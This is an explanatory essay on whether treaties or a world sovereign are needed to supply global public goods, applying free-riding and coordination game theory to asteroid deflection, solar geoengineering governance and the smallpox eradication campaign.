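# When treaties can prevent global catastrophe and when only a world sovereign could

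## Public goods, enforcement and what a world sovereign is

A global catastrophe is an event that could kill or ruin people in most countries at once, such as a large asteroid strike, a pandemic or a nuclear war. About 200 states are responsible for preventing such events, and no government stands above them. States can sign treaties, but any state may refuse to sign, and signatories can usually withdraw. People have long disagreed about whether treaties are enough. Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that only a universal monarch could settle disputes between rulers who were equals, and Albert Einstein called in 1946 for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts that Thomas Hobbes thought a ruler over states unnecessary and that Immanuel Kant feared one would become despotic. In the twentieth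 century economists approached the question by asking who will pay for something that everyone enjoys whether they pay or not.

### Global public goods and free riding

Economists' stock example of a public good is the lighthouse. One ship's use of the light leaves just as much for the next ship, and the keeper cannot hide it from ships that have not paid. Whiteside (2009) uses this example in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of the economist Scott Barrett's 2007 book of the same name, which applied the idea to relations between states. A global public good reaches every country once someone supplies it, and nobody can withhold it from any of them. The absence of smallpox is one example. Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the summary of a talk by Barrett, adds asteroid deflection, polio eradication, a common system of international time and the mitigation of climate change.

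Free riding means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to provide it. If solving a problem benefits every country about equally but burdens only the country that solves it, each country would rather wait for another to act. The 2008 essay *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* lists climate change, terrorism and humanitarian intervention among the problems that powerful states have repeatedly tried to leave to others.

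The term "global public good" is easy to stretch too far. Barrett applied it to the protection of human rights, partly because violations distress people everywhere who sympathise with the victims. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, another review of the book, objects that on this reasoning covering up a massacre might spare people distress as well as preventing it would, and more cheaply. Anomaly would keep the term for outcomes that people of any moral view can recognise as beneficial, such as avoiding an asteroid impact.

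### How contributions add up

The damage from free riding depends on how countries' contributions combine. Each country i contributes qᵢ, and every country then receives an amount G of the good.

- **Best-shot good:** G = max(q₁, …, q_N). Only the largest single effort counts. When someone collapses in the street, one call brings the ambulance and the tenth call adds nothing. Barrett's name for this is "single best effort".
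- **Weakest-link good:** G = min(q₁, …, q_N). The smallest effort sets the level for everybody. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's example was a dike around a circular island, where the sea comes in at the lowest stretch however high the neighbours have built theirs.
- **Aggregate-effort good:** G = q₁ + … + q_N. Every contribution counts the same. In a valley where households heat with wood, the air clears a little for each fire that someone leaves unlit.

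Mutual restraint is a public good that people supply by not doing something, as when neighbours keep quiet at night. It is an aggregate-effort good if the noise builds up from many houses, and a weakest-link good if one noisy house can wake the whole street. The difference matters a great deal for weapons, because with some of them a single violator is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that most real problems are less extreme forms of the weakest-link and best-shot cases, which they call weaker-link and better-shot. In a weaker-link good the smallest contribution matters most, and in a better-shot good the largest does, but the other contributions still add something. In their weaker-link example, two countries contributing one unit each produce a benefit of 4 for everyone, while one country contributing both units produces 3.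 In their better-shot example, the shared effort produces 6 and the concentrated one 7. Pest control is weaker-link, while vaccine research is better-shot, since the second polio vaccine was still worth having after the first. They also class treaty verification as better-shot and treaty enforcement as weaker-link. One country with good satellites can do much of the monitoring for everyone, but smugglers will go through whichever port has the weakest customs checks.

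### Two kinds of problem

Take two countries, A and B. Each can contribute to a public good or not, and contributing costs 3. Suppose first that the good depends on aggregate effort, and that each contribution gives both countries a benefit of 2. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

*A cooperation problem*

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
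| **A does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B contributes, A gets 1 by contributing and 2 by free riding. If B does not, A gets −1 by contributing and 0 by staying out. A therefore does better by not contributing, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both end up with 0 when they could both have had 1. This is the prisoners' dilemma, and it can also arise among more than two countries. If a contribution takes 1 from the country that makes it and gives b to each of N countries, including the contributor, the dilemma arises whenever bN > 1 > b > 0, because contributing then benefits the world as a whole but leaves the contributor worse off.

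If the good is instead a weakest-link one, contributing still costs 3, but each country gets a benefit of 4 if both contribute and no benefit otherwise.

*A coordination problem*

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **A does not** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Here A wants to contribute if it expects B to, and to stay out if it expects B to stay out.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. In symbols, Vᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(dᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every party i and every alternative dᵢ, where Vᵢ is party i's payoff, sᵢ is its choice and s₋ᵢ is the others' choices. The cooperation problem has one equilibrium, in which nobody contributes. The coordination problem has two, one in which both countries contribute and one in which neither does, and both countries prefer the one in which they contribute.

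A treaty can deal with the coordination problem because the countries lack only confidence in each other. Once A and B have each promised to contribute, and each believes the other, neither has a reason to break its word. In the cooperation problem, a promise doesn't change the payoffs, so a country that signs still gains 1 by cheating. International law makes treaties binding, under a rule that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies and that *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* discusses, but there is no court or police force to enforce them. According to *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, a strong climate treaty would have to give countries incentives not only to keep their promises but also to join with serious commitments and to remain members.

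Barrett (1999) writes that in a single round of the prisoners' dilemma, decentralization is "fatal to the collective good". But states deal with each other repeatedly, and a treaty can change the payoffs. A self-enforcing agreement is a treaty that states join and obey out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes one way environmental treaties can achieve this. The members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, which penalizes leaving. In Barrett's model of such treaties, this penalty keeps some countries in the treaty while the rest free ride.

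A long list of signatories is weak evidence that a treaty has overcome free riding. Under the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, European states agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 levels. Arce and Sandler point out that most signatories had met or nearly met the target when they adopted the protocol, and that on average two-thirds of the required cut came before the protocol was drafted. Such a treaty is self-enforcing because it requires almost no change from its signatories.

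The type of good does not by itself determine whether countries face a coordination problem or an enforcement problem. In one of Arce and Sandler's weaker-link games, each unit costs 2 and further units bring sharply smaller benefits. At equilibrium, one country contributes a single unit and nets 1, while the other contributes nothing and nets 3. Each would net 4 if both contributed two units, but neither will move there alone. So a good that looks like the island dike can still invite free riding, because costs matter as well as the formula for combining contributions. Even so, the broad pattern is that the international system is "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination", as Barrett (2016) puts it on a lecture slide.

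### Anarchy and the world sovereign

Enforcement between states is hard because there is no authority above them, a condition that international relations scholars call anarchy. The term does not mean disorder. The "English school", of which Hedley Bull was a leading member, holds that states under anarchy still form a society with working rules, and everyday shipping and air travel support this view.

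A world sovereign is the opposite of anarchy. The idea starts from the sociologist Max Weber's *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), which defined the state by its means rather than its aims, as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, extends this definition to the whole planet and divides it into four parts. Force is under unified control, so those who wield it cannot act independently of one another. The people subject to the world state regard its force as rightful, so a global armed gang would not qualify. The world state has the exclusive right to enforce the law, and it can act as a single agent. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, adopts the definition but concentrates on a monopoly over the weapons with which states make war, which he thinks nothing can replace.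 His world state would take all nuclear weapons from existing states and be strong enough to stop any smaller group from building new ones.

A world sovereign is an authority that has a monopoly on legitimate force over all states and can compel them. Wendt allows that it could leave culture, economic policy and local politics to its members, subcontract enforcement to national armies, and have no single leader. But it cannot let a member opt out on matters of organised violence. Wendt thinks a completed European Union, extended to the globe, would be a world state. The actual EU falls short because it left defence to its members, and *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* notes that it had no power to keep Britain out of the Iraq war.

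### Enforcers short of a sovereign

Between a bare treaty and a world sovereign lie several bodies that can compel some states to do some things.

A hegemon is a single state strong enough to coerce the others. Barrett's 2016 paper, *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation*, starts its analysis of environmental problems from the absence of such a state. Supporters of a Pax Americana argue that American authority could arise with less upheaval than a world state. Craig's 2008 essay on world government counters with the example of Iraq, where the use of American force provoked local resistance, alienated allies and tired the American public. Craig adds that illiberal nuclear powers would refuse to live under such an order, and a hegemon cannot safely coerce a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

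Another enforcer is a club of countries that withhold trade from outsiders. Suppose A and B each gain 2 from trading with one another, and a country that contributes refuses to trade with one that does not. Both then lose 2 whenever only one of them contributes. In the payoff table for the cooperation problem, −1 and 2 become −3 and 0, which turns it into exactly the coordination problem. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reaches the general version of this result, that linking trade to a public good yields, at best, a coordination game. Even then, the outcome in which nobody contributes remains an equilibrium, so someone still has to get enough countries to move together. *Earth stewardship* gives two examples, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which threatened to restrict trade with countries outside it, and the economist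 William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club.

The United Nations Security Council is formally the closest body to a world sovereign, since it can order sanctions or authorise force on behalf of all UN members. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto its decisions, so the Council can be used to coerce a weaker state when those five agree, but not to coerce any of the five themselves.

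All these bodies depend on states that would rather leave enforcement to others. If enforcement is a weaker-link good, as Arce and Sandler hold, states will free ride on it just as they do on the public goods it is meant to secure.

### When a problem requires a world sovereign

The classic argument for government runs straight from free riding to the state. Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, traces it to Hobbes: everyone prefers the peace that mutual restraint would bring, nobody has a reason to restrain himself alone, and so it is rational for all to set up a power that makes them. Taylor observes that most economists who write about public goods have kept the core of this, treating the failure of voluntary supply as at least a first case for state action. Applied to the whole world, the argument would make every undersupplied global public good a reason for a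 world state. It passes over self-enforcing treaties and partial enforcers, and it takes for granted that the new authority would succeed. A stricter test is that a problem requires a world sovereign only if:

1. no feasible treaty would be self-enforcing;
2. no partial enforcer would suffice;
3. a sovereign would in fact do better.

The Helsinki case shows why the condition about treaties should count only those that supply enough of the good to remove the danger, since a treaty can hold together only because it demands nothing. The condition about partial enforcers depends largely on who the likely violator is, since trade sanctions that would make a small exporter comply may not work on a great power.

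People most often skip the comparison with how sovereigns actually perform. National governments have the monopoly of force that Weber described, but they have not abolished crime or pollution. A world sovereign might miss a few people creating a danger in a rented laboratory, just as a national police force might. It could also create new dangers. Kant expected laws to lose their force as a government extended its range, and he expected a universal monarchy to end in despotism. People living under a world tyranny could not flee abroad or hope for a foreign army to free them.

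A problem that meets all three conditions would show that a sovereign is required, but not that one is attainable. Wendt, who believes a world state will come, explains why need alone will not produce it. Hobbes gave people living under a state a reason to obey it, but he did not show how people without a state could create one. Submitting to a common power may be rational for all of them together but irrational for each, because whoever disarms first is at the mercy of those who have not, and no authority yet exists to punish cheating on the founding agreement. Rousseau thought that kings would never give up their powers voluntarily, so only a revolution could found a European federation. He suspected that the revolution might do more immediate harm than the federation would prevent for ages.

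## Asteroid defence and solar geoengineering: what one state can do alone

A single state could protect the world from an asteroid without a revolution and, in most cases, without a treaty. Deflection is a best-shot good, meaning that one successful mission protects every country, and a state able to fly the mission may have enough at stake to pay for all of it. A single state could also cool the planet by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere, but many other countries might not want it to.

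### Why one state will pay for everyone

Barrett (2008), in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering*, gives a condition that applies equally to asteroid defence. If the benefit to the country that gains most from a project (B₁) exceeds the project's cost (C), somebody will almost certainly carry it out, because that country would rather pay for everything than go without.

Rusty Schweickart, a former astronaut, guessed that a deflection mission might cost $500 million to $1 billion, according to *To Deflect Killer Asteroids, Humanity Must Work Together*. Suppose a mission costs $1 billion and is sure to work, and the asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting Earth and would do $10 trillion of damage. The world's expected loss without the mission is then $100 billion. A large country that would suffer a tenth of the damage has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it comes out $9 billion ahead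 by paying for the whole mission, even though nine-tenths of the benefit goes to foreigners. A small country that would suffer 0.5% of the damage has an expected loss of only $500 million, so it would not pay for the mission alone, but it doesn't have to, because the large country gains by paying.

If the mission cost $15 billion instead, no country with $10 billion at stake would fly it alone, but two such countries could split the cost and both gain. A treaty can deal with this coordination problem.

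Few states can act. Aerospace Corporation (2021) counted five countries able to launch interplanetary missions (the United States, Russia, India, Japan and China), plus the European Space Agency (ESA). The other members of the United Nations, nearly 190, depend on them. The Richmond Fed points out that rich countries have the most to lose economically, and that the United States, Britain and the European Union have done the most to fund asteroid tracking and defence.

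### Waiting for someone else

Having several capable states can make it more likely that none acts. Anomaly observes that free riding tends to leave even goods of this kind undersupplied. Suppose six space powers would each lose $10 billion if none launched a mission, a mission costs $1 billion, and each must decide without knowing what the others will do. In one equilibrium, each holds back with the same probability q. Each state is then indifferent between launching, which costs it $1 billion for certain, and waiting, which loses it $10 billion if the other five also hold back. So 10q⁵ = 1, which gives q ≈ 0.63, and the chance that all six hold back is q⁶, or about 6%. With only two powers, it would be 1%.

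Real governments can talk to each other, so they could agree on which country launches. The agreement would hold without an enforcer, because the chosen country would still rather pay $1 billion than risk $10 billion.

The incentive is weaker before anyone has found a dangerous asteroid, when there is no particular date or place to worry about. In 2009 the United States was the only country with an active government programme to find and track such objects, according to a National Academy of Sciences report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009). But although Congress told NASA to survey asteroids larger than 140 metres by 2020, the survey was still incomplete in 2021, according to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Clarifying the Planetary Defense Mission*. The White House had also not answered a 2008 request from Congress to recommend an agency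 to take charge of deflection.

### DART and 2024 YR4

NASA has nonetheless tested a deflection. On 26 September 2022 its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos. Dimorphos took roughly twelve hours to orbit Didymos, so astronomers could measure the push by timing the orbit. If Dimorphos had only absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, each orbit should have become about 7 minutes shorter. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu, Scheirich et al., 2023) reports that it became 33.0 minutes shorter, give or take 1.0.

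The extra push came from debris, which flew backwards off the surface and drove the asteroid forwards, as exhaust drives a rocket. Researchers express this as β = 1 + p/(mv), where p is the momentum the debris carries back along the line of impact and mv is the momentum of the spacecraft. A β of 1 would mean the debris added nothing. According to *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025), β for DART was between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on the density of Dimorphos, which DART did not measure. ESA's Hera mission should narrow the range. The method works, but nobody can yet predict how hard a given collision will push a given asteroid.

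Astronomers found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, in late December 2024. On 27 January 2025 the odds that it would hit Earth passed 1%, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the UN's space office its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The estimated chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 peaked at 3.1% before further observations ruled out a collision. Such odds often rise before they drop sharply, because better measurements shrink the region the asteroid could pass through while Earth is still inside it.

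By June 2025 the concern was that asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon, and that debris from the impact might have endangered satellites. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again, but *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* (Strickland, 2026) describes how two of them obtained time on the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. They found that the asteroid would miss the Moon by about 22,900 kilometres. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* credits close collaboration between ESA's asteroid centre, NASA's and the Webb team. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that the asteroid poses no risk to Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

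Nobody had to compel the agencies to do this, because they all wanted the answer and sharing measurements costs almost nothing. The episode was an easier test than a real deflection would be, since no government had to spend a billion dollars or choose whose territory to put at risk.

### How a deflection could go wrong

A government facing a 3.1% chance of an asteroid impact has a difficult choice about when to launch a mission. Aerospace Corporation's *Planetary Defense*, drawing on a 2017 exercise, warns that an early mission is more likely to answer a false alarm, while a late one costs more and leaves less room for failure. No country keeps a rocket on alert for this purpose. A state that had rushed to launch against the asteroid 2024 YR4 in February 2025 would have wasted money on a false alarm.

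A partly successful deflection could do harm. Hitting an asteroid with a spacecraft years ahead mainly changes when the asteroid arrives. Earth travels at about 30 kilometres a second, so it takes around seven minutes to move by its own diameter. If a mission shifts the arrival by too little, the asteroid still hits Earth, but in a different place. Country A could launch to save its own cities and drop the asteroid on country B, which had been in no danger. The range for β is wide, so a push could easily be larger or smaller than intended.

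It is unclear who would authorise such a mission. *Who Owns Outer Space?* (2023) finds no agreement on who should check the science, assess the risk or make the decision, and asks what would happen if a permanent member vetoed action in the Security Council. A state that went ahead regardless might plead necessity under international law. Space agencies have a joint body for planning missions, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, but it works by consensus, and the Outer Space Institute warns that this could let a single member interfere with its recommendations.

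Whoever can push an asteroid away from Earth could in principle push one towards it. The Institute of International Relations Prague's *Building planetary defense governance* predicts that governments will sooner or later regard deflection technology as dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and military applications. As a weapon it would be slow and hard to aim, and it would need an asteroid that was already going to pass close by. Nuclear explosives are the more immediate worry, because they may be the only option against a large asteroid found late, and there is little agreed law on using them for this.

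### The price of cooling the planet

Stratospheric aerosol injection would imitate the cooling effect of a large volcanic eruption. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where the gas formed particles that reflected sunlight and cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5°C over the following year or so. Aircraft could maintain a similar haze for as long as someone paid for the flights. The haze would do nothing about ocean acidification, which is caused by carbon dioxide itself.

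Barrett collected two early estimates of the cost of solar geoengineering, $8 billion a year to offset all greenhouse gas emissions at the time and $1 billion a year with engineered particles. He compared them with an estimate from 2000 that climate change would cost the United States about $82 billion in present value, or roughly $2.5 billion a year. On those figures, the United States would act alone at $1 billion a year but would need partners at $8 billion. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015) also uses a figure of about $8 billion a year, for a fleet of modified aircraft. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, claims that its powder would cost only a few dollars a kilogram when made in bulk. Nobody has built such a fleet, so all these figures are untested estimates. Even if the true cost were several times higher, a large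 economy could still afford the programme.

### The free driver

Every country wants the same result from asteroid defence, but countries differ on what temperature they want. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) names India, Brazil and Indonesia among those that would prefer less sunlight, which would probably leave Germany, Britain, Canada and Russia worse off.

The economist Martin Weitzman called the result a "free-driver" problem. Each country i has a preferred level of cooling xᵢ. Cooling is so cheap that he treats it as free, and he assumes that no country can undo what another has done. A country that wants more than the current level adds to it, and a country that wants less can do nothing. The level y therefore ends up at

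y = max(x₁, …, x_N).

Solar geoengineering also follows the best-shot formula, except that countries have to live with an amount of cooling they may not want. Each new state that gains the ability can increase the cooling but not reduce it.

In Weitzman's model, every country loses λ for each unit of cooling above its preferred level and 1 − λ for each unit below it. He suggests λ = ¾ because he considers too much geoengineering riskier than too little. For example, five countries with equal populations might want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6 units of cooling.

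| Level of cooling | Wants 0 | Wants 1 | Wants 2 | Wants 3 | Wants 6 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 3 | 2.25 | 0 | 13.5 |

One unit is best for the five together. Left to themselves they get six, and only the country that wanted six is content.

Weitzman's remedy is a vote in which any increase needs support from three-quarters of the world's population and any decrease needs support from one-quarter. In the example, four of the five would vote to go from 0 to 1, which is enough. Only three would vote to go on to 2, and only one would vote to go back to 0, so the level stays at 1. He proves that under his assumptions this rule always picks the level with the smallest total loss. It also avoids the disputes over payment that hinder emissions treaties, since almost nobody has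 to pay anything.

But the outvoted country can still fly its planes and cut its own loss from 1.25 to zero. The voting rule is therefore not self-enforcing, so Weitzman gives his assembly an executive arm to penalise states that disobey. That would be a world government for one subject, and he concedes that the proposal is almost surely naive.

The model overstates the free driver's power. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) disputes the assumption that nobody can reverse the cooling, since an opponent could release potent warming gases such as chlorofluorocarbons. It also concludes that such retaliation could leave both sides worse off than if neither had started. The model also leaves out sanctions and force. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, so a programme needs flights every year, and a stronger state could ground them. It would have to do so early, because if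 flights stopped abruptly after decades of masking heavy emissions, the hidden warming would arrive quickly. This danger, known as termination shock, would threaten even those who had opposed the programme.

### Who governs solar geoengineering

No state has deployed solar geoengineering, and companies were the first to try selling it. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, sends up balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". Mexico banned the practice in 2023 after the company released sulphur dioxide there. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported that the firm had 13 months of cash left by December 2026. Stardust, a more serious venture, wants governments as its customers. It has raised $75 million (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Clubic's *Cette startup à 60 millions de dollars veut bloquer le soleil* reports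 that Stardust will not reveal what its particles are made of until it has a patent, although its chief executive says he wants regulation and hopes for something like the Montreal Protocol.

Little international law constrains them. Parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity have adopted a de facto moratorium on large-scale geoengineering, but IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) points out that it does not explicitly forbid small commercial research. Experts who contributed to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a 2026 briefing for the British Parliament, worried that no binding international framework covers research specifically. Britain opposes deployment but is funding five small outdoor experiments.

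Several hundred researchers have signed an open letter for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which would also end public funding for developing the technology. Church (2026), who campaigns against geoengineering at the Center for International Environmental Law, reports in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* that African ministers and a growing number of Pacific island states have moved towards supporting such an agreement. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment, which stops short of a permanent ban. Church also reports that the sponsors of two resolutions on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly withdrew them. Supporters of research are organising too. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberate climate intervention, and Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*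 (2026) found them divided over money, governance and deployment.

A non-use agreement would depend on mutual restraint, and a single defector could undo everyone else's effort. Signatures from cool, rich countries would therefore prove little, as they did in the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur. African support is more significant, because hot countries have more to gain from cooling. Barrett doubted in 2008 that states could keep such a promise once warming became frightening, and Lazard finds in *Planetary Power* (2026) that states and companies are increasingly looking to solar geoengineering for strategic advantage.

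States seldom need an agreement to supply a good that one of them can afford alone, but they may need one to restrain its use, for example to prevent a badly aimed asteroid deflection or a haze that half the world does not want. Asteroid defence fails the first condition for requiring a world sovereign, because states with enough at stake will act anyway and an agreement on who launches would enforce itself. Solar geoengineering may meet that condition, but it meets the second only if the free driver is a great power that others cannot coerce. On the third, a sovereign could enforce a single level of cooling but would still have to choose that level for countries that want different climates.

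## Smallpox eradication: a weakest-link success without world government

Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link good, because the virus had to stop spreading in every country. One country can pay to deflect an asteroid, but no country could have eradicated smallpox by vaccinating only its own people. Botswana eliminated the disease, but it returned from South Africa. States achieved eradication without any authority able to compel them, although they nearly failed because they lacked fairly small sums of money.

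### The vaccination threshold

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by R₀, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, each infected person infects only (1 − p)R₀ others. Once that number falls below 1 the disease dies out, so the share of its people that a country must vaccinate is at least

p_c = 1 − 1/R₀.

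Polio has an R₀ of about 6, so its herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/6, or about 83%. If 80% of people are immune, ten cases lead to twelve more and the outbreak grows. At 85%, ten cases lead to nine and it shrinks. Measles can be more than twice as contagious as polio, so stopping it can require vaccinating more than 90% of people. The formula assumes that the vaccine always works and that people mix evenly.

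*Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes elimination, which means no new infections in one area, from eradication, which means no new infections anywhere and no risk of return. In Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication*, a disease is eradicated only if every country vaccinates at least a threshold share of its population, p_c. Formally, min(p₁, …, p_N) ≥ p_c, where pᵢ is the share vaccinated in country i.

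A population will not reach the herd immunity threshold if people get vaccinated only when it is in their own interest. Vaccination has drawbacks for each person, including the risk of side effects. As coverage approaches the threshold, an unvaccinated person's chance of infection falls towards zero, and at some point the drawbacks outweigh the benefit of avoiding that small risk. Barrett shows that this happens however small the drawbacks are, so governments have to step in.

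### Why the last country may not finish

Barrett then models what governments would do if each cared only about its own citizens. With identical countries, there can be two equilibria. In one, every country controls the disease by vaccinating fewer people than the threshold requires, and must continue indefinitely. In the other, every country reaches the threshold, the disease disappears and vaccination can stop. Countries that prefer the second outcome have a coordination problem.

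Countries can get stuck at controlling smallpox without eradicating it only if vaccination is expensive relative to the disease. The condition is c > (1 + α)b, where c is the cost of vaccination, b is the cost of an infection, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much a country's risk of infection depends on its own population rather than on foreigners. Smallpox killed nearly a third of the people who caught its major form, so vaccination was cheap relative to the disease. Under this model, we would not expect countries to have settled for control.

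Coordination can still fail for other diseases (Barrett's Proposition 5). Suppose nine of ten countries have eliminated a disease, and the tenth could do so for $100 million. It would save itself $60 million in future illness and vaccination, and it would save each of the others $50 million, because they could stop vaccinating. The world would gain $510 million by spending $100 million, but the tenth country would lose $40 million, so it prefers to live with the disease. Being last also weakens its motive, because its people no longer catch the disease from neighbouring countries and so gain less from eliminating it.

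Barrett concludes that eradication will sometimes need very strong international institutions. But his model doesn't include payments between countries. In the example, any one of the nine could give the tenth country $40 million and still gain $10 million. Once the other countries have eliminated the disease, eliminating it in the last one can become a best-shot good, which a single donor has reason to supply.

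### The campaign of 1967 to 1980

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox within ten years and promised 25 million doses of vaccine. Member states agreed in 1959, and WHO then spent about $500,000 a year on the programme, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. A WHO conference in 1960 urged countries to synchronise their campaigns, but Brazil and many African states declined to start one, according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen 2019).

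The United States offered more support in 1965, after President Lyndon Johnson looked for a project to mark International Cooperation Year. With support from both superpowers, WHO began an intensified programme on 1 January 1967. Smallpox was then endemic in 31 countries and killed 1.5 to 2 million people a year.

WHO first recommended vaccinating 80% of the population in every endemic country, and later everyone. But high average coverage could still leave gaps. Some Indian districts reached 90% and still had outbreaks nearby, partly because vaccinators met their quotas by vaccinating the same schoolchildren many times while missing children who were not in school.

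The programme therefore moved to surveillance and containment. Teams with jeeps and motorbikes searched villages, markets and houses for people with the rash. When they found a case, they isolated the patient and vaccinated everyone in the area, including people who had already had the vaccine. Smallpox suited this method because the rash was easy to recognise. People could also carry the virus for up to 17 days before they fell ill and became infectious, which left time to trace and vaccinate a patient's contacts. No animal harboured the virus, and survivors were immune for life. A country could stop transmission this way without reaching a vaccination target for its whole population.

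The bifurcated needle, which has two prongs, made the work much cheaper. A thousand needles cost $5, vaccinators could sterilise and reuse each one hundreds of times, and a vial of vaccine was enough for four times as many people. Villagers could learn to use the needle in 15 minutes.

Within two years, 17 of the 21 countries in western and central Africa were free of smallpox. India reported 188,003 cases in 1974, 86% of the world's total, but none in 1976. The campaign stopped transmission in Ethiopia during a civil war, but refugees carried the virus back into Somalia, which had the last endemic case in October 1977. WHO declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

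### Who paid, and what it was worth

The intensified programme started with a budget of $2.4 million, about $50,000 for each country that needed a campaign. Barrett notes that WHO's members approved it by only two votes. WHO's director-general expected the programme to fail and wanted an American to run it so that the Americans would take the blame.

For the first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash, or less than $1.4 million in total. By the end, international contributions had reached about $98 million, while the endemic countries had spent about $200 million. Most of the $98 million must therefore have arrived later or in other forms, such as donated vaccine.

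The United States had a strong reason to pay for smallpox eradication. In 1968 it spent $92.8 million vaccinating its own people against the disease, and nine of them died of complications. Foreign donors gave slightly more than one year of that spending to the whole eradication campaign over thirteen years. The United States could have covered their entire contribution and recovered the money within about a year of ending vaccination at home. A large country is willing to pay for asteroid defence under the same condition, when its own benefit exceeds what it spends.

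Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concludes that free riding should not have threatened either the elimination of smallpox in each country or the financing of countries that needed help. Yet the financing nearly failed. Donors were cautious because earlier attempts to eradicate malaria and other diseases had gone badly, but contributions stayed small even after the method had been shown to work. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* attributes this to rich countries' expectation that somebody else would pay and to the lack of any lobby for eradication. Both explanations are plausible, since several governments could afford the campaign and none of them risked losing an election by waiting.

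Barrett put the ratio of benefits to costs at about 90:1 in the earlier paper and at over 400:1 in 2007. The estimates can differ this much because such a ratio depends heavily on whose costs count and how much weight future savings get. Suppose, for illustration, that eradication saves the world $1.35 billion a year forever. The Center for Global Development estimates that smallpox cost that much annually in the late 1960s.

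| Discount rate | Present value of savings | Compared with all costs ($298 million) | Compared with donors' costs ($98 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $27 billion | 91:1 | 276:1 |
| 3% | $45 billion | 151:1 | 459:1 |

Leaving out the endemic countries' spending triples the ratio. This is partly justified, because those countries were already spending about $10 million a year on smallpox in 1967, so part of their $200 million was not an extra cost. But the ratio then measures the return on foreign aid rather than the return to the world. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* finds that studies also differ in how they discount benefits that last forever. On any of these figures, the benefits of smallpox eradication far exceeded its costs.

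### Who used force

Zhdanov's original plan relied on compulsory vaccination. The programme later discouraged compulsion, which Cohen says had provoked hostility in communities, but did not eliminate it. Nepali Times' *how nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* describes coerced vaccination as uncommon but cites the historian Paul Greenough, who found that campaigners in India and Bangladesh sometimes used heavy-handed methods. In Bihar in 1975, for example, health officials arrived at a tribal family's house with police.

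Between 1973 and 1975, American doctors working under WHO's auspices intimidated local health officials in South Asia and used coercion. These tactics helped contain outbreaks but left health workers and the public resentful, and may have turned people against later vaccination campaigns.

WHO's staff therefore took part in coercing individuals, but WHO could not coerce governments. The police in Bihar answered to Indian authorities, and a government could refuse to take part in the campaign. WHO had to make participation attractive by supplying expertise, equipment and modest sums of money. The chapter *India and the Himalayan Area* in WHO's official history records that it even bought locally made jeeps in India, although it usually left such purchases to the government.

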